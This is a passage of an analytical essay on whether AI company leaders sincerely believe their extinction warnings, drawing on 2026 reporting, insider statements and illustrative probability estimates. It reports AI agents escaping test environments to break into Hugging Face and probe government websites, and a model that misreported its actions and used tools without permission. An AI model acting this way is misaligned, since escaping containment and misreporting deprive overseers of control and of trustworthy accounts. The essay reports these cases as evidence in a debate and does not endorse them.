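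*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) gives the fullest example. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. Critical is the most dangerous rating in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for handling risky models, which require it to halt development of any model that reaches that rating. Days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models reach such ratings.

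OpenAI denied the report, as Bilge and Miotti note. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's fuller reply. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities, so much of the dispute is over whether that counts as disbanding. Constantin's more substantial worry is that no single team now sees all the risks together.

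The same article contains the best example of a broken promise in this material. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI smarter than humans, and committed 20% of its computing power to the effort over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Bilge and Miotti describe the commitment as "evaporating". Because OpenAI publicly specified the amount, purpose and period, outsiders can compare what it did with what it promised.

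In OpenAI's favor, Bilge and Miotti also report that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. They say OpenAI had to pause because a group of its agents had recently escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their account is plausible, but a company that ignored its own framework would not have kept its largest run on hold. OpenAI had said only that the model "may have" critical capability, so it was not yet clearly required to halt development.

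### Commitments to pause, and actual pauses

The most important promises in this area are those to stop if a company's models become too dangerous. Such promises don't constrain a company until the danger is close, and several companies have loosened them as it approached. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and chose reviewers who share its concern, so its grades may be harsh, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

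Anthropic's change was the most striking, because it had emphasized such commitments the most. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited the decision in a public statement against the company in November, The Next Web reported. Whether this was a breach depends on how one reads the original policy. A company that reserves the right to revise a published policy hasn't lied when it revises it. But people relied on the commitment because they expected it to hold under commercial pressure, and it gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it under that pressure.

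Later in 2026 the companies did slow down at several points. OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model had got worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain, who leads the safety staff at the centre of the Preparedness dispute, gave the Journal an interview about the decision. OpenAI was therefore still able to stop a release on safety grounds about two months after the team's reported break-up.

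The cancellation is weaker evidence about extinction risk. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its actions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The loss was also brief, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's halts in training probably cost it more relative to any gain in sales. In *Did OpenAI lose control?*, Ruiz reported a second halt in September, after agents escaped a closed test environment and probed government websites. But both halts followed embarrassing incidents, and a company with no fear of extinction might also have stopped training to protect its reputation.

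Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

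The delay probably does little to protect the public, because it binds only Anthropic, and rivals a few months behind can keep training. As evidence of what Amodei believes, though, Anthropic's sacrifice matters more than the public benefit, and six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company about to sell shares. The delay would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had been behind its rivals. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz's reading of the record is that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

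### What racing shows about belief

A leader can believe that AI might kill everyone and still build it if he thinks rivals would build it anyway, though ControlAI's method may lead readers to infer that he can't. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for building AI. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and he also believes that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he gives no test for when that would be.

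Racing is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose a sincere leader in this position would keep building 80% of the time, and an insincere one always would. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the leader was sincere should lower it only to about 44% after seeing the company build. These figures are invented, but the evidence is weak whenever both kinds of leader would probably do the same thing.

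Conduct is better evidence of whether a leader believes the warnings when believers and non-believers would act differently, and rules that bind every company are the best case. A leader who races only because rivals do should welcome a rule that slows them all down, whereas one who doesn't believe the warnings has little reason to, unless the rule favours his own firm. By this measure, Altman's reversal on licensing counts against him more than any model he has released, since a federal licence would have restrained his American competitors too. The reversal isn't decisive, because a licence would not have restrained Chinese competitors.

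By the same measure, Amodei does better in 2026 than in 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for coordinated limits on the pace of progress and committed Anthropic, without waiting for anyone else, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. In November, OpenAI described its own version of this access, involving four outside groups, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and several of his co-founders also signed a petition for the means to pace AI, alongside Jain and others who have worked at OpenAI.

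These acts are consistent with leaders sincerely wanting a way out of the race, but most are still requests and pilot schemes. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf would not let him decide the pace of AI development, because he thinks a company that is ahead should not set it for everyone. Amodei's principles will be a harder test of belief once legislators turn them into a bill, because in 2024 Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement provisions.

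## Whether the warnings are sincere or strategic

Arguments about the leaders' sincerity mix up four claims: that the leaders don't believe their own warnings, that they believe them but exaggerate, that they believe them and also profit from them, and that some leaders are more frightened than they admit in public. Evidence for one claim can count against another. For instance, an executive who plays down the danger in front of Congress is hard to accuse of inventing it for publicity.

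### What ControlAI's argument needs

When ControlAI counts "even the CEOs of the largest AI companies" among the worried, it makes a claim about what the executives believe. If they were pretending, ControlAI would have to rely on the scientists instead. If they were exaggerating, the probabilities they quote would lose more credibility than their basic admission of the risk. A profit motive alone would not discredit the probabilities or the admission, since people often make money by saying true things.

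Bilge does not seem to have published a general view on whether the executives are sincere. He came closest in the 2025 article, where he and Miotti accused Altman of underplaying the risk since mid-2023. This suggests Bilge thinks Altman believes the risk is greater than he says.

*Artificial Guarantees*, meanwhile, encourages readers to distrust the same people's word. It can be right both to believe their warnings and to distrust their promises. A company gains from a promise as soon as it makes one, so a record of broken promises is a good reason to discount the next. An admission is more credible if the speaker gains nothing by it, which is why a historian who distrusts a politician's excuses may still believe his confession. But if the warnings bring in investment or favorable laws, they deserve the same distrust as the promises.

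### The case that the warnings are strategic

Critics say the warnings advertise the companies' products to investors, because anything that could end the world must be very powerful. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of imminent human-level AI keeps money flowing into data centres. In its view, talk of existential risk often has the same effect, because it makes flawed systems look all-powerful and feeds the idea of an arms race with China. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff similarly thought the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were in effect shouting "hold me back!"

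AI Now describes the effect of the warnings, though, and a warning can attract investors whatever the speaker's motive. The companies could also advertise the technology's power by promising cures or profits, without mentioning death. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that researchers with no corporate stake were warning of the danger years before these companies existed. It also points out that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns but left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had described in 2015. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* recalls that he did tell senators the technology could go "quite wrong", but someone using doom as a sales pitch would have emphasized the danger more.

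A more specific accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, from the other end of the political spectrum, describes a strategy in which a company persuades the public that it alone cares about safety, gains influence over the regulators, and then has them outlaw its competitors, especially open models that anyone can download and run. The economics are plausible because a large company can absorb the cost of licences and audits, which could put a small one out of business.

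This explanation fits OpenAI's 2023 proposal for licences much better than its later conduct. A company seeking regulatory capture would have kept asking for licences, but Altman later called government approval "disastrous" and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic is harder to judge because it does ask for binding rules. The California law it endorsed in 2025 applies to the largest developers, so it would do little to hold back small ones. But the limits Amodei now wants on the speed of development could help Anthropic keep its lead. His proposals may be both sincere and good for the company.

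AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, has published a detailed version of the argument that the warnings distract from present harms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) begins with the American cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research, a tactic other industries copied. He argues that AI executives escape regulation in a new way, by drawing attention away from documented harms and towards enormous future ones.

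Much of Kayser-Bril's evidence is about timing. In March 2023, when Musk and others called for a pause on new language models, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. None of the executives who signed the call went on to pause. By September, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril also sees a precedent in Musk's hyperloop, a proposed system of transport capsules, which he says Musk promoted in 2013 to block a high-speed railway in California.

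Kayser-Bril doesn't show that the warnings caused von der Leyen to change course, though the sequence is suggestive. He also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were only two of its many signatories. The failure to pause is weak evidence of bad faith, for the same reason that racing is. His observation that the nuclear industry always minimised its own risks can even count against his argument, because if frightening the public were a good way to avoid regulation, we might expect an industry with a real catastrophic risk to have tried it.

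Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Popular Science that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. He is right in principle, but legislators have limited time, so the warnings could have crowded out work on discrimination even if nobody intended that.

### Which executives warn and which don't

If extinction warnings were good for business, the biggest technology companies should be issuing them. The journalist Garrison Lovely tested this in *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* in December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. He reviewed their leaders' public statements, which he also gathered in *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, and found that Musk was the only current head who had explicitly said that AI poses an existential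 risk.

Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the prospect "overhyped" in 2018, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg had apparently asked Musk at a 2014 meeting to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

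A year later the pattern had largely held. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) found that Meta's leaders still rarely addressed extreme risks. It also quoted Pichai saying at the 2025 Paris summit that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Pichai is a mixed case, since he has elsewhere called the underlying risk of disaster "pretty high".

Lovely's comparison is strong evidence against a conspiracy of the largest companies, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because their interests differ from Nvidia's or Meta's. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone and would lose from any slowdown, while a specialised company might gain from rules that prevent others from having powerful models. One reader replied to Lovely that Microsoft benefited from both positions, because its subsidiary GitHub defended open-source AI while its partner OpenAI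 argued that the most powerful models were too dangerous to release openly.

The sincerity of older statements is somewhat easier to judge. Altman wrote his 2015 blog post nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, and Legg gave his estimate in 2011, long before anyone was selling chatbots. Lovely would bet that the founders' statements from a decade ago are close to what they really thought.

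But Altman could gain from warning about AI even before he had a product to sell. He was setting up OpenAI with Musk by the middle of 2015, and Musk had been warning about AI since at least the year before. The danger was a large part of the case for a new laboratory, so voicing it could attract money and researchers who were uneasy about Google. Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction. An opportunist would have behaved this way, stressing the risk while doing so helped OpenAI and dropping the subject once it invited regulation.

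Lovely instead prefers the explanation that the founders were genuinely worried and then came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allows that they may have changed their minds. Altman's public statements fit all three explanations, and his return to graver language in 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle which is right. Amodei's record is a little more helpful. In October 2024 he published 14,000 words on how well things could go with AI, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer", which would be an odd choice if Anthropic were using fear as marketing.

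### What insiders said in September 2026

Testimony from inside the companies is more direct evidence of what the leaders believe. An anonymous employee at one of them, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". In September 2026 several people said much the same under their own names.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he heard the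 same people "express fear privately".

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that two people still at Anthropic backed him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In a passage that The Daily Wire quotes, Marks explained that developers who believe the warnings continue anyway because they have commercial incentives and think they are racing less responsible rivals.

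Hubinger's post is good evidence of his own beliefs. Marks gave no figures to support his remark about seniority, so it is an impression, though he was well placed to form one. Coxon was reporting other people's private conversations. Axios offers some support, since its reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". Even fear expressed in private can be slightly misleading, because a company that recruits people worried about AI may also reward them for sounding worried.

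Amodei then came close to confirming Coxon's account. He told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). The same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. Since he was also calling for a slowdown, he presumably meant that companies had understated the risks. The blogger paddo argues that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei proposed to keep building at a controlled pace.

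Many people suspected a publicity stunt. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that observers widely saw Hubinger's post as either a gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. The Daily Wire called the episode "an op". The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon minutes before his thread appeared, and officers of three AI policy groups shared the thread within 15 minutes. All three groups had links to funding from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor.

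The first of these facts shows planning, but anyone who wants people to notice a resignation might brief a newspaper. Coxon denied on Fox News that he had coordinated with a third party. The money is also weak evidence. Tallinn has funded several groups that campaign on AI risk, so the people most likely to share such a thread would often have received his funding. The content was also bad for Anthropic. Coxon accused the company of acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger told potential investors that it had no plan for its central technical problem.

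Coxon also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, forfeiting them, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns OpenAI equity, but he criticised OpenAI in the same post. A bigger weakness is that he spent only four months at Anthropic, which limits how much he can have learned about its leaders.

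David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave a more mixed account when he testified to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he calls the claim that extinction warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", because such concerns go back decades. The companies therefore didn't invent the idea, but they could still be using it for their own purposes. Krueger allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mainly desperate, a few years from building something that scares them and hoping someone would defuse the race. He also said that they want to make "tons of money", and that some people in the industry would welcome AI replacing humanity. His testimony thus includes three of the four claims and rejects only the claim that the fear is fake.

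### How much a warning should change a reader's mind

A leader is sincere here if he believes his own warnings, whether or not he also profits, and strategic if he doesn't. Suppose a reader gives even odds that a leader is sincere, and that 90% of sincere leaders and 60% of strategic ones would warn the public. Out of 100 leaders of each kind, 90 sincere and 60 strategic ones would give warnings. Hearing a warning therefore raises the chance that the leader is sincere from 50% to 90/150, or 60%.

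A costly signal, meaning a statement or act that would hurt a leader who didn't mean it, is much stronger evidence of sincerity. Fewer leaders would send one, whether sincere or strategic. If 60% of sincere leaders would and only 10% of strategic ones, the chance that a leader who sends one is sincere rises from 50% to 60/70, or about 86%. All these percentages are invented.

Much of the dispute is about the 60% chance assigned to a strategic leader giving an ordinary warning. Critics who think fear helps sell AI would put it higher. Lovely's comparison suggests a lower figure, because most heads of large technology companies who dismiss the risk don't claim to believe in it. At 20%, an ordinary warning would raise the chance that a leader is sincere to about 82%. But a strategic founder of a specialised company may behave differently from the heads of large ones.

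The eight entries for Altman on ControlAI's page aren't independent evidence that he is sincere, because if he had a commercial reason for the first warning, he probably had a similar reason for several of the others. A reader who started at even odds and treated them as independent, each 90% likely if he is sincere and 60% likely if he isn't, would end up 96% confident in his sincerity, which is too high. A new statement is stronger evidence when the speaker's incentives have changed, so a warning from before OpenAI existed and one from shortly before a share sale are stronger evidence together than two from the same year.

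The leaders themselves have made fewer sacrifices that suggest they are sincere. Anthropic's six-week delay in training is a modest example. Coxon's lost shares are strong evidence that he is sincere, but he can only report what he heard from his superiors.

### Why sincere leaders could still be wrong

None of this shows whether the forecasts are correct. Newport accepts that the companies believe in superintelligence. He suspects they have other motives too, such as OpenAI's interest in selling shares, but the more he talks to people connected to them, the more he thinks futurist beliefs drive the companies' riskier decisions. He still thinks those beliefs are false, and says that making language models larger won't be nearly enough to produce superintelligence.

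Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, also grants that many founders held these fears long before their companies planned to sell shares, but he objects to the reasoning. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, exposure to it, and vulnerability to it. He argues that the warnings are clear that all of humanity is exposed, but vague about the hazard and the vulnerability. If the route to extinction is an engineered virus, the virus is the direct hazard, and virologists know more than AI researchers about whether one could kill everybody.

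The size of the audience proves nothing either, because repetition can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew about 6 million in 2024. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes the difference partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it.

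Hubinger was alarmed because AI had begun to speed up its own development faster than Anthropic expected. Newport regards that kind of self-improvement as an old Silicon Valley trope. They disagree about the technology, and showing that either man is sincere would not settle the disagreement. Outside opinion helps somewhat because it is free of the companies' incentives. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

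Newport thinks the leaders' sincerity is a reason to worry. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on their winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way, and he gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example. He therefore wants someone to intervene against the same companies that ControlAI wants to stop, although he thinks the danger their leaders warn about is a fairy tale.
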